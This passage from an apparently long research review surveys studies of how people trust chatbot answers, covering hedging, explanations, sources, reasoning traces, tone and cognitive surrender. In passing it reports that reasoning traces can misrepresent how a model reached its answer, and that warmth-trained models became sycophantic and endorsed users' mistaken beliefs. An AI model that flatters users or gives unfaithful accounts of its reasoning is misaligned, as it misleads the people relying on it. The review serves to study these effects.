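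The discrimination gap is large for all three models, at 0.14 to 0.19. The calibration gap is 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM 2, but only 0.02 for GPT-4o mini. So the evidence that readers are much worse calibrated than the model comes from the multiple-choice questions, where readers were mostly overconfident.

Some of that overconfidence may be due to the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions that spread model confidence roughly evenly, so participants saw a much larger share of doubtful answers than an ordinary user would. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of the original 5,000 trivia questions but only 63% of the 336 selected. A participant who knew the model's usual accuracy and rated every answer 85% likely to be right would have looked overconfident by 22 points. The distortion is smaller for GPT-3.5 (63% on the full set, 55% on the selection) and negligible for PaLM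 2 (51% and 50%). The selection is less likely to explain the low AUCs, because the models' own confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well above chance on the same questions.

Among these laypeople, those who rated their knowledge of a topic above 50% had an AUC of 0.600 on GPT-3.5's answers, compared with 0.579 for the rest. This difference is not reliable, but self-rated knowledge is a weak measure of expertise.

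### Hedging and length

In a second experiment, with 179 new participants, the models wrote explanations in nine styles that combined three levels of certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") with three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest style gave only the answer and the statement of certainty, in about nine words. The style did not depend on the model's confidence, so one participant might read "I am sure" and another "I am not sure" about the same answer.

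For all three models, readers were least confident in answers that included "I am not sure" and most confident in those that included "I am sure". The Bayes factors were above 100, so the data were over 100 times more probable if this wording affected readers' confidence than if it did not.

Readers also had more confidence in long explanations than in short ones, and more in short ones than in a bare answer with a hedge. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the Bayes factor favoured "no difference" by about four to one. Both AUCs were lower than in the first experiment, probably because hedges unrelated to the model's confidence misled people.

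Steyvers and colleagues suggest that participants read superficially and treated length as a sign of quality. They point to a similar bias in peer review, where people find longer reviews more persuasive even when the information is the same. But the longer explanations in this experiment also contained more reasons, so participants may have been responding to those instead. If so, the reasons persuaded participants as much when the answer was wrong as when it was right.

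### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Because readers respond to hedges, a developer could try to make the hedges informative. Steyvers and colleagues tested a rule that chooses the wording from the model confidence $p$ using two thresholds:

$$
\text{wording} = \begin{cases} \text{“I am not sure”} & \text{if } p \leq \theta_1 \\ \text{“I am somewhat sure”} & \text{if } \theta_1 < p \leq \theta_2 \\ \text{“I am sure”} & \text{if } p > \theta_2 \end{cases}
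$$

For GPT-3.5 the thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75. The model's confidence in the invented answer C was 0.46, so the answer would have come with "I am not sure", and the reader who gave it 0.95 would have had some warning.

The researchers simulated this rule by keeping only the ratings from the second experiment where the wording happened to match what the rule would have chosen. No participant used a system that followed it. In this subset, readers' AUC was 0.69 for GPT-3.5, 0.65 for PaLM 2 and 0.69 for GPT-4o mini, up from about 0.6 with default explanations. Their calibration error fell to 0.150, 0.225 and 0.111, respectively. For GPT-4o mini, readers' error was lower than the model's own, which was 0.141.

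The researchers chose the thresholds afterwards to give the best scores, which makes the result look better than it otherwise would. But averaged over all the threshold settings they tried, the GPT-3.5 figures were an AUC of 0.649 and a calibration error of 0.203, still better than with default explanations. A further experiment with 81 people and less formulaic hedges produced similar improvements.

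Participants in the multiple-choice groups also picked an answer themselves. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time and were about as accurate as the model (51% versus 52% for GPT-3.5, and 45% versus 47% for PaLM 2). Their accuracy did not improve on questions where the wording matched the model's confidence.

This is because a warning about one option gives readers little help in finding the right one among the others. If the model gives C a probability of 0.46, the other three options share 0.54, an average of 0.18 each. The model always answers with the option it gives the highest probability, so even a doubtful answer is usually more likely to be right than any single alternative. These participants rarely knew enough to pick a better one. "I am not sure" is more useful to someone who can look the answer up, ask an expert or leave the question blank.

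Better wording also cannot make a hedge more informative than the model confidence behind it. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and finds that model confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUC mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In one scenario it describes, withholding low-confidence answers to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% would also discard more than half of the right answers. Even a reader who made perfect use of honest hedges would face the same trade-off.

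### What readers take a phrase to mean

The three hedges in the experiment had an obvious order, but ordinary answers use many more. Psychologists have studied how people turn such phrases into numbers since the 1960s, typically by asking them for a probability, a range or a rating for each phrase. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, converted the results of several such studies to a common scale and averaged them for each of 115 phrases. "Very likely" averaged 0.85, "likely" 0.66, "possible" 0.46 and "unlikely" 0.20.

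These averages are approximate. "Absolutely certain" scores lower (0.92) than "certain" (0.96), presumably because the figures come from different studies. The averages also hide disagreement between people, who use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025). People read the same phrase as a higher probability when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one. When a statement contains two such phrases, listeners tend to average them, so "likely" and "possible" together would come to about 0.56.

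Language models interpret phrases such as "unlikely" much as people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to assign a numerical probability to each of 11 expressions. The models' average numbers followed the same order as people's but were somewhat higher, except for fixed points such as "impossible" and "even chance". The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people. If a model uses "unlikely" for a slightly higher probability than a patient would, the patient will underestimate the risk of side effects that the model calls unlikely.

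Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked separately what number the phrase meant. The second number differed from the original by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. For Mistral 7B, a small model, the difference was 27 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time. The strongest models therefore translate between numbers and phrases fairly consistently. They may still do so badly when the number is their own confidence in an answer, or when they have prior information about the subject. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) found that 7 of 10 models interpreted the phrases much as people do, but that prior information about whether a statement was true influenced the models' interpretations much more than people's.

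Duan and colleagues studied how models use the phrases in their own answers. They gave each model a list of hedges to include, recorded whether the answers were right, and fitted a number to each phrase to best predict correctness. The table compares GPT-4o's values on a set of science questions with the human averages.

| Phrase | Human average | Fitted value for GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
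| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The second column of numbers estimates how often answers containing each phrase were right, although Duan and colleagues describe it as the confidence GPT-4o expresses with the phrase. The researchers used only 300 questions from each dataset to fit these numbers, so a value of zero for "likely" much more plausibly reflects a handful of wrong answers than GPT-4o using the word to mean "impossible". The individual numbers therefore deserve little weight.

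In a more robust test in the same study, the researchers scored each answer by the average confidence people assign to the hedges in it, as a reader with no other information might. These scores separated right from wrong answers better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where the AUC was 0.41, meaning that the more confidently worded answers were more often wrong. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses people's average ratings of hedges to choose which phrase a model should write at each level of confidence.

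### From one answer to the next question

A reader's judgement also depends on what she has already seen the model do. After a chatbot solves a physics problem, she will probably expect it to manage simple algebra but draw no conclusion about Japanese literature. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls this pattern of inference the human generalisation function. After seeing model $f$'s answer to question $x'$, a person gives probability $b(x \mid x', f)$ that it will answer another question, $x$, correctly.

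Researchers collected 18,972 examples of how people revise their expectations of a language model after seeing an answer, using questions from 79 test tasks. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then gave their estimate again. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions the estimate did not change, so the researchers focused on pairs where a change was likely. They also trained a small language model to predict when people would change their estimates. It predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, a wrong answer to a basic question about colour was likely to affect beliefs about a complex chemistry question, but a right answer was not.

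These beliefs matter because people choose what to ask. A standard test fixes the questions in advance. In use, accuracy is

$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\; t(x, f(x))$$

where $h(x \mid f)$ is the share of questions $x$ among those people give to the model, and $t$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because $h$ depends on what people believe about the model, a more capable model can have lower accuracy in use.

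Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. The first can do only arithmetic. Its user soon realises this, asks it only arithmetic questions and gets no wrong answers. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. Its user concludes that it is good at mathematics and asks it all three kinds of question. If she asks the same number of each, a third of the answers are wrong, even though this model can do more than the first.

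Their evidence that this happens with real models is weaker. They scored eight models by how well people's predicted beliefs matched the models' actual answers. GPT-4 had the best score when both kinds of mistaken belief counted equally, and the worst when misplaced confidence counted 99 times as much. With the second weighting, though, scores ranged only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model. That score is almost entirely the average doubt about wrong answers, so people would give GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62% probability of being right, and Alpaca's about 61%. Such high trust in both models' errors is more striking than the small difference between them. Another weakness is that the beliefs were the trained model's predictions, based on a single previous answer.

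Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, explain why the inference goes wrong. A person who can solve a hard problem can usually solve an easy one, so failing an easy problem is strong evidence of low ability and solving a hard one is strong evidence of high ability. People apply the same reasoning to AI, which Dreyfuss and Raux call human projection. This reasoning works only if problems that are hard for people are also hard for the AI.

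ChatGPT 3.5 correctly answered 82% of 414 school mathematics problems, compared with 67% for people, but its errors were unrelated to how hard people found each problem. An error on an easy problem was therefore no stronger evidence of low overall accuracy than an error on a hard one. The 911 participants who predicted its performance still expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard. They also lowered their estimates more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one, and raised them more after it solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one.

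The mistake can lead to too much reliance or too little. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux chose easy problems, which people got right 78% of the time, and hard ones, which people got right 23% of the time. The AI was right 66% of the time on both. The best policy was to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones, which gives an average of 72%, compared with 66% for using the AI for everything. When the AI had a name and a human-like manner, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

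In a field experiment with a chatbot that gives parenting advice, users relied too little on a highly accurate source because its mistakes looked odd. Parents saw real answers from the chatbot that were equally useless, but only some were mistakes a person might make. For a question about which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is a more human mistake than advice on baby food. When participants could choose between a link to the chatbot and a link to articles, 39% chose the chatbot after seeing the less human mistakes, compared with 49% after the more human ones.

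People may also assume at first that an AI is about equally good at everything. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered sets of 12 trivia questions and estimated the score of either another person or an AI system. Participants expected the AI's ability to vary less from topic to topic than a person's. Those who got no feedback also expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 points and another person to beat them by 0.8, although the researchers had matched the AI's accuracy to people's.

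A newer experiment complicates this account. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with one, three or five errors planted in either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. More errors led to lower bids, but bids did not differ significantly between people who saw errors on easy diagrams (23 cents on average) and those who saw them on hard ones (25 cents).

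Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an unfamiliar pattern of errors if it is clear enough to learn. For example, people know what calculators can do, even though calculators are very different from people. In this experiment, the diagrams came in approximate order of difficulty, and participants saw a summary of the results before they bid. Chatbot users, by contrast, usually ask questions in no particular order of difficulty, and they often don't find out which answers were wrong.

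## Explanations, citations and tone as causes of misplaced trust

Readers who never learn which earlier answers were wrong have to judge the next one by what is on the screen, usually a few sentences of explanation, perhaps some links, and a warm or neutral tone. A feature informs readers if it helps them follow right answers and reject wrong ones, but only persuades them if it makes them follow more of both. A rough test is whether the feature increases the difference between the share of right answers people follow and the share of wrong answers they follow. Answer length seems only to persuade, since Steyvers and colleagues found that longer answers raised readers' confidence without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

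### Explanations and sources

Chatbots usually add supporting details to their answers, and most researchers in this field call these details an explanation. An explanation gives reasons to accept the answer but doesn't necessarily describe how the model reached it. Many people assume it does. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT in June 2024. Nine of them took its explanations to be at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers.

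ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the tasks, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of those. Participants then repeated the tasks with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain step by step or say why it might be wrong. They changed their answers in only 3 of 47 repeated tasks, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8. The sample is small, but it suggests that asking the same chatbot for more detail can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

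The main experiment tested this on 308 American adults. Each answered eight two-option questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, after seeing an answer from an invented model called Theta. The researchers used GPT-4o to write an explanation supporting the right answer and another supporting the wrong one. Participants saw Theta's answer alone, with the explanation, with three links, or with both. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

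| Shown with the answer | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The first gap is negative because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly. The wrong answers therefore seemed more plausible than the right ones even without explanations.

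Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11.0 percentage points and with wrong ones by 4.6. This gap is weak evidence that explanations help users tell right answers from wrong ones, because the paper reports no significant difference between the two increases, and agreement with wrong answers had less room to rise. Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.0, as an informative feature should.

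Developers shouldn't necessarily remove explanations and leave only the links, because explanations may help more when a model is more accurate. Because Theta was wrong half the time, people did best with sources alone, at 52.6% correct compared with 47.7% for explanations alone. But if people followed a better model's right and wrong answers at the same rates as Theta's, they would do better with explanations alone than with sources alone once the model was right more than about 75% of the time. With a model that is right 90% of the time, they would score 72% with explanations, 69% with sources and 74% with both. Persuading people to follow a model is useful when the model is usually right, but it doesn't help them notice its errors.

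Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. Among participants who saw a wrong answer, 65% wrote a follow-up question they would have liked to ask when the answer had no explanation or sources, compared with 28% when it had an explanation.

### How sources helped when few people opened them

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. Participants opened at least one link for 26% of the answers that came with sources. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click and 19.5% when there were no links.

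People who click may be more careful to begin with, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Still, 45 participants wrote that they went against Theta's answer when it conflicted with the sources. But even among people who opened a link, 63% kept the wrong answer.

The presence of links also affected people who never read them. Participants described sources as a sign of credibility and their absence as a "red flag". Links raised average confidence after a wrong answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, almost as much as an explanation did (5.47). Sources therefore persuade as well as inform, and in this experiment informing had the stronger effect because the links were good. They came from the AI search engine Perplexity, and the researchers found that all of them were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues cite earlier evaluations in which AI search engines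 often gave inaccurate citations, and they suspect, but did not test, that poor links could increase trust in wrong answers.

### Visible contradictions

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered yes, then gave the country's population as about 213 million, roughly half the continent's population of about 430 million. Another described skin as having a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

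Participants followed these contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for consistent explanations of wrong answers. The contradictions arose naturally in the model's text, so the comparison is between three questions and nine others, and those three may have been easier. About 70% of the time, people accepted an answer even though the text in front of them contained the evidence against it. This is less encouraging than the gap between the two rates, but it is the result I would expect to hold up in a better experiment.

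### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

Many recent models write out lengthy reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Research has found that a trace can misrepresent how the model actually reached its answer, even though it looks like a record of that process. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show users a summary of the trace.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how traces affect people who can follow the subject but probably can't solve the problem. They recruited high-school graduates, assigned 25 to each of five groups, and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

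| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments make people accept more answers, right or wrong, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell the difference. Their figures only partly support this. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but full traces raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Summaries slightly raised acceptance of right answers and slightly lowered acceptance of wrong ones. People who saw full traces judged 60.4% of answers correctly,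 the same share as people who saw arguments on both sides.

The groups were also small. Each made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is about 7 points. Chance could easily have produced the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% with arguments on both sides. The two-sided format is promising where accepting a wrong answer would be especially harmful, but this experiment does not show that it works better than a trace.

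It also has a weakness, because a model can argue against any answer. For one correctly solved integral, the argument against the answer listed mistakes a solver might make, such as mishandling a substitution, but the solution contained none of them. A generic list like this gives readers little help in judging which side is stronger.

Participants also said 83% of the time that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the full trace. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the argument afterwards, with instructions to explain why the answer was correct. A feeling of understanding is evidently a poor guide to whether an explanation describes what the model did.

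### Explanations for radiologists

The most favourable result for explanations comes from a study of specialists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 20 real cases each to 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each case included a short description and at least one scan, and the radiologists wrote their diagnoses in their own words. One group worked without a model. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

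Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no model support (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The plain diagnosis added 5.0 points and the list 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. Comparing step-by-step reasoning with the plain diagnosis better isolates the effect of the explanation, and that difference was 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2).

Some of that difference probably comes from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised its diagnostic accuracy to 80%, from 75% with the plain format. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. It disappeared when they kept only the cases in which every format was equally right or wrong, although this also removed the cases where the model's help mattered most.

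Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to radiologists getting better at spotting and correcting the model's errors, but their data on wrong diagnoses do not show this. Radiologists agreed with wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time when the model gave step-by-step reasoning, and between 25.0% and 30.6% of the time when it gave little or no explanation.

The list of alternatives did worse. When its top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists agreed with it between 63.3% and 80.0% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five named conditions looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth. If so, showing alternatives does not always encourage doubt. But GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, and the wrong cases differed between groups. Some may have been harder to diagnose than others.

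### Explanations for medical students

A trial with less experienced participants had a very different result. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied 111 medical students who had finished their basic courses but not begun their main clinical training. The students answered 25 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. One group saw no explanations, one saw correct AI explanations, and one saw plausible but misleading ones, which often used accurate premises to support a false conclusion.

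According to *Study*, a trade report on the trial (Solan, 2026), students without explanations got 21% right, those with correct explanations 23%, and those with misleading explanations 9%. Both kinds of explanation raised average confidence from 1.42 to about 1.9 on a three-point scale. In the misleading group, confidence was similar for right and wrong answers.

When students saw misleading explanations, 91% of their answers were wrong, and 70% of those errors were the particular wrong option that the explanations promoted. Students therefore chose the promoted option about 64% of the time. With correct explanations, they chose the right option only 23% of the time. This difference is puzzling if both kinds of explanation pointed to an answer equally clearly. Poor quality is an unlikely reason, because *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*,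 a commentary that discusses the trial, describes the correct explanations as rigorously verified. They may have explained the medicine without making it obvious which option to choose. If so, the trial shows how much harm a persuasive wrong explanation can do, but it is weaker evidence that correct explanations are useless.

The researchers also wrote the explanations to mislead, and *When AI Persuades* (2026) found that such explanations persuade best when they look like expert communication. A model's ordinary mistakes may be less convincing.

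### Whether explanations help only people who can check them

These results may differ because an explanation helps people who know enough to check it and misleads everyone else. Radiologists can compare each step with what they know, but students who have not begun clinical training mostly cannot.

The best test so far is *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026), which gave the same skin disease diagnosis task to 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that explanations from a language model improved laypeople's diagnoses by about 13% when the AI was right and worsened them by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong. Medical students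 deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

This supports half of the reconciliation, since expertise protected people from bad explanations. There is less evidence that explanations help experts. The radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses about as often without an explanation as with one. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists improved when an image classifier explained its predictions, but only from 79.9% to 82.7%. With explanations, 34 of them did better and 20 did worse.

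The other half, that explanations do not help people who can't check them, is wrong as it stands. Laypeople in the skin study gained when the AI was right. If the 13% gain and 21% loss are measured from the same starting point, laypeople would benefit overall whenever the AI was right more than about 62% of the time. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants who said they could not solve a problem judged the AI's answer correctly 46.7% of the time without an explanation and 58.9% with a full trace. Those who said they knew the answer did best without an explanation, at 80.0%, compared with 63.6% with a trace. This is the reverse of what the reconciliation predicts, but the second comparison is very uncertain because few participants said they knew the answer.

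The ability to check an answer therefore seems to matter mainly when the model is wrong. A user who can't check an answer relies on how persuasive it is. This improves her results if the model is usually right, but does the most damage when it is wrong. Different errors also take different skills to catch. Anyone who can divide 213 by 430 can find the mistake about Brazil, but catching a false premise about a rare disease requires outside knowledge.

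Expertise protects experts only when they use it. In the skin study, physicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view deferred to it more, especially when a language model's explanation accompanied the suggestion. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* quotes the lead author as concluding that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner".

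### Warm and neutral chatbots

Tone is a simpler case, because an emoji contains no evidence about whether an answer is right. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested the effect of tone on 199 people, who each answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. The chatbot was wrong on half of the questions. One version used a neutral tone, and the other rewrote the same answers with emotional words and emojis, opened with "Amazing question!" and closed with an offer to explore the subject together. Participants could use any website or other chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

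When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant agreed with it (coefficient 0.72, p = 0.030). Someone who would otherwise have agreed half the time would agree about two thirds of the time. The coefficient for right answers was almost as large (0.66, p = 0.057), which suggests that warmth persuades people whether or not the answer is right, although Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect was significant only for wrong answers. The evidence for any effect is modest, since the result for all answers combined was not significant (p = 0.077).

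Warmth also had no significant effect on accuracy, possibly because people who reject one wrong option out of four may pick another. The contrast in tone was smaller than intended because participants rated even the neutral chatbot as fairly warm, at 4.78 compared with 5.66 for the warm one.

Whether people checked the answers depended much more on the person than on the answer. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Participants were no more likely to open one when the chatbot was wrong, and its warmth made no significant difference. Those who reported more trust in chatbots were much less likely to open a website. Yazan and colleagues treat this as trust that participants had before the task, but they measured it afterwards. Someone who had just caught the chatbot in several errors might well have reported less trust as a result, so the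 lower trust ratings may be partly an effect of checking rather than a cause of it.

Opening ordinary websites did not predict higher accuracy either, whereas clicking the links in the experiment by Kim and colleagues did. This may be because Kim and colleagues supplied links that mostly contained the right answer, while Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which popular sources conflict. One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress from the Champawat district of India, but a search readily turns up pages that name mosquitoes.

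### Warmth training and flattery

Yazan and colleagues changed only the tone and kept the facts the same, but training a model to be warm may also change the facts it gives. In a 2025 study cited by Palod and colleagues, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher retrained five models to write more warmly and found that their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks that included medical questions and conspiracy theories. The retrained models were also more sycophantic, meaning they tended to agree with users or please them at the expense of accuracy. They were more likely to endorse a user's mistaken belief, especially when the user expressed sadness.

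If warmth makes people more willing to agree with a model, and warmth training makes the model less accurate, then such training raises trust while lowering reliability. No experiment described here has tested both effects together by showing people a model's answers from before and after the training.

Sycophancy can lower trust in a chatbot as well as raise it. In *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024), one group answered factual questions with standard ChatGPT and another with a version designed to be sycophantic. People who used the sycophantic version reported less trust in it and were less willing to keep using it when they had the choice. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) found that the effect depends on how friendly the chatbot is. Adapting its opinions to the user's made an already friendly chatbot seem less authentic and lowered trust, but made a less friendly one seem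 more genuine and raised trust.

People may discount flattery when they notice it, which would fit both results, but few seem to notice ordinary warmth. When Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only 7 of the 199 mentioned its warmth, and four of those counted it against the chatbot.

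## How often people follow wrong answers and ignore right ones

Most experiments on explanations and tone compare different ways of presenting an answer. They can't show whether people would have done better with no answer, because every participant gets one. A comparison group that works without an assistant can show this, and can separate the mistakes an assistant causes from those people would have made anyway.

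### Puzzles with an assistant that is wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. Each participant answered seven puzzles, and most could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short justification.

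The first experiment had 359 participants, of whom 121 had no chatbot.

| | Puzzles answered correctly |
| --- | --- |
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

A correct chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points, and a wrong one lowered it by 14 (15 in the paper's abstract). These averages include the nearly half of puzzles on which participants never opened the chatbot. When they did open it, they followed it 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong.

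Participants followed about 80 of every 100 wrong answers they got from the chatbot, but many would have given the same tempting answer without it. They opened the chatbot on 52.8% of the puzzles where it was wrong. If an unopened chatbot had no effect, the whole 14.3-point loss in accuracy came from those puzzles, where it amounts to 14.3/0.528, or about 27 points. By this rough estimate, only about 27 of the 80 wrong answers people followed replaced an answer that would have been right.

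The chatbot also raised participants' self-confidence. Those who had it averaged 77.0% confidence in their own answers, compared with 65.3% for those who didn't. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. Since the chatbot was wrong about half the time, its users got about 51% of the puzzles right overall. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 26 points, compared with about 20 points for people working alone.

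Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their data clearly show that people adopted the answers, but give much less evidence about how closely people scrutinized them. The analysis counts it as surrender whenever a participant consulted the AI and followed a wrong answer, whether they worked through the justification and missed the flaw or copied the answer without reading the justification.

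### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, 485 people had the chatbot for every puzzle except one, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy on the puzzle without a chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among participants who opened the chatbot at least twice, those under time pressure got 71.3% right when it was correct, more than people without time pressure got right alone, and 12.1% right when it was wrong.

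Hurried participants followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as unhurried ones did (72.3% and 74.6%), although Shaw and Nave had expected time pressure to make people rely on it more. Hurried participants followed its right answers less often (67.4% and 80.3%), perhaps because some ran out of time. Time pressure hurt participants more when they rejected a wrong answer, because they then had to solve the puzzle themselves. Under time pressure, they rejected a wrong answer and found the right one in 6.2% of consultations where the chatbot was wrong, compared with 19.7% across all three experiments.

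In the third experiment, 450 people answered puzzles online. About half received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was wrong | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Correct with no chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
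| Correct when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback widened the gap between how often people followed right answers and how often they followed wrong ones from about 8 points to about 35. People became much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they also became much better at the puzzles themselves. When the chatbot was wrong, the paid group scored 19 points lower than it did without the chatbot, and the unpaid group scored 12 points lower. That difference may be chance, because each person answered only one puzzle without the chatbot. Still, there is no sign that payment and feedback reduced the harm of a wrong answer compared with no answer.

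The experiment doesn't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference. If it was the feedback, ordinary users won't get the benefit, because they rarely learn straight away that an answer was wrong.

### The disappearance of "I don't know"

All of these participants had to give an answer. Outside the laboratory, people can also say that they don't know, and sometimes they should. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this choice, with 3,132 people. Participants got six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian animated film, and could leave any question blank or say that they didn't know.

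The researchers wanted questions that a language model would get wrong, so they asked about details too minor to appear in most online text. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the model declined 6%. In a repeat with stored wrong answers from the same model, the figures were 44% and 3%.

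In three larger experiments, half of the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer. The table shows the results per 100 questions from the experiment that reminded participants of these stakes before every question. The number of wrong answers is 100 minus the other two numbers.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
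| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI, no stakes | 28 | 40 | 32 |
| AI, no stakes | 11 | 87 | 2 |
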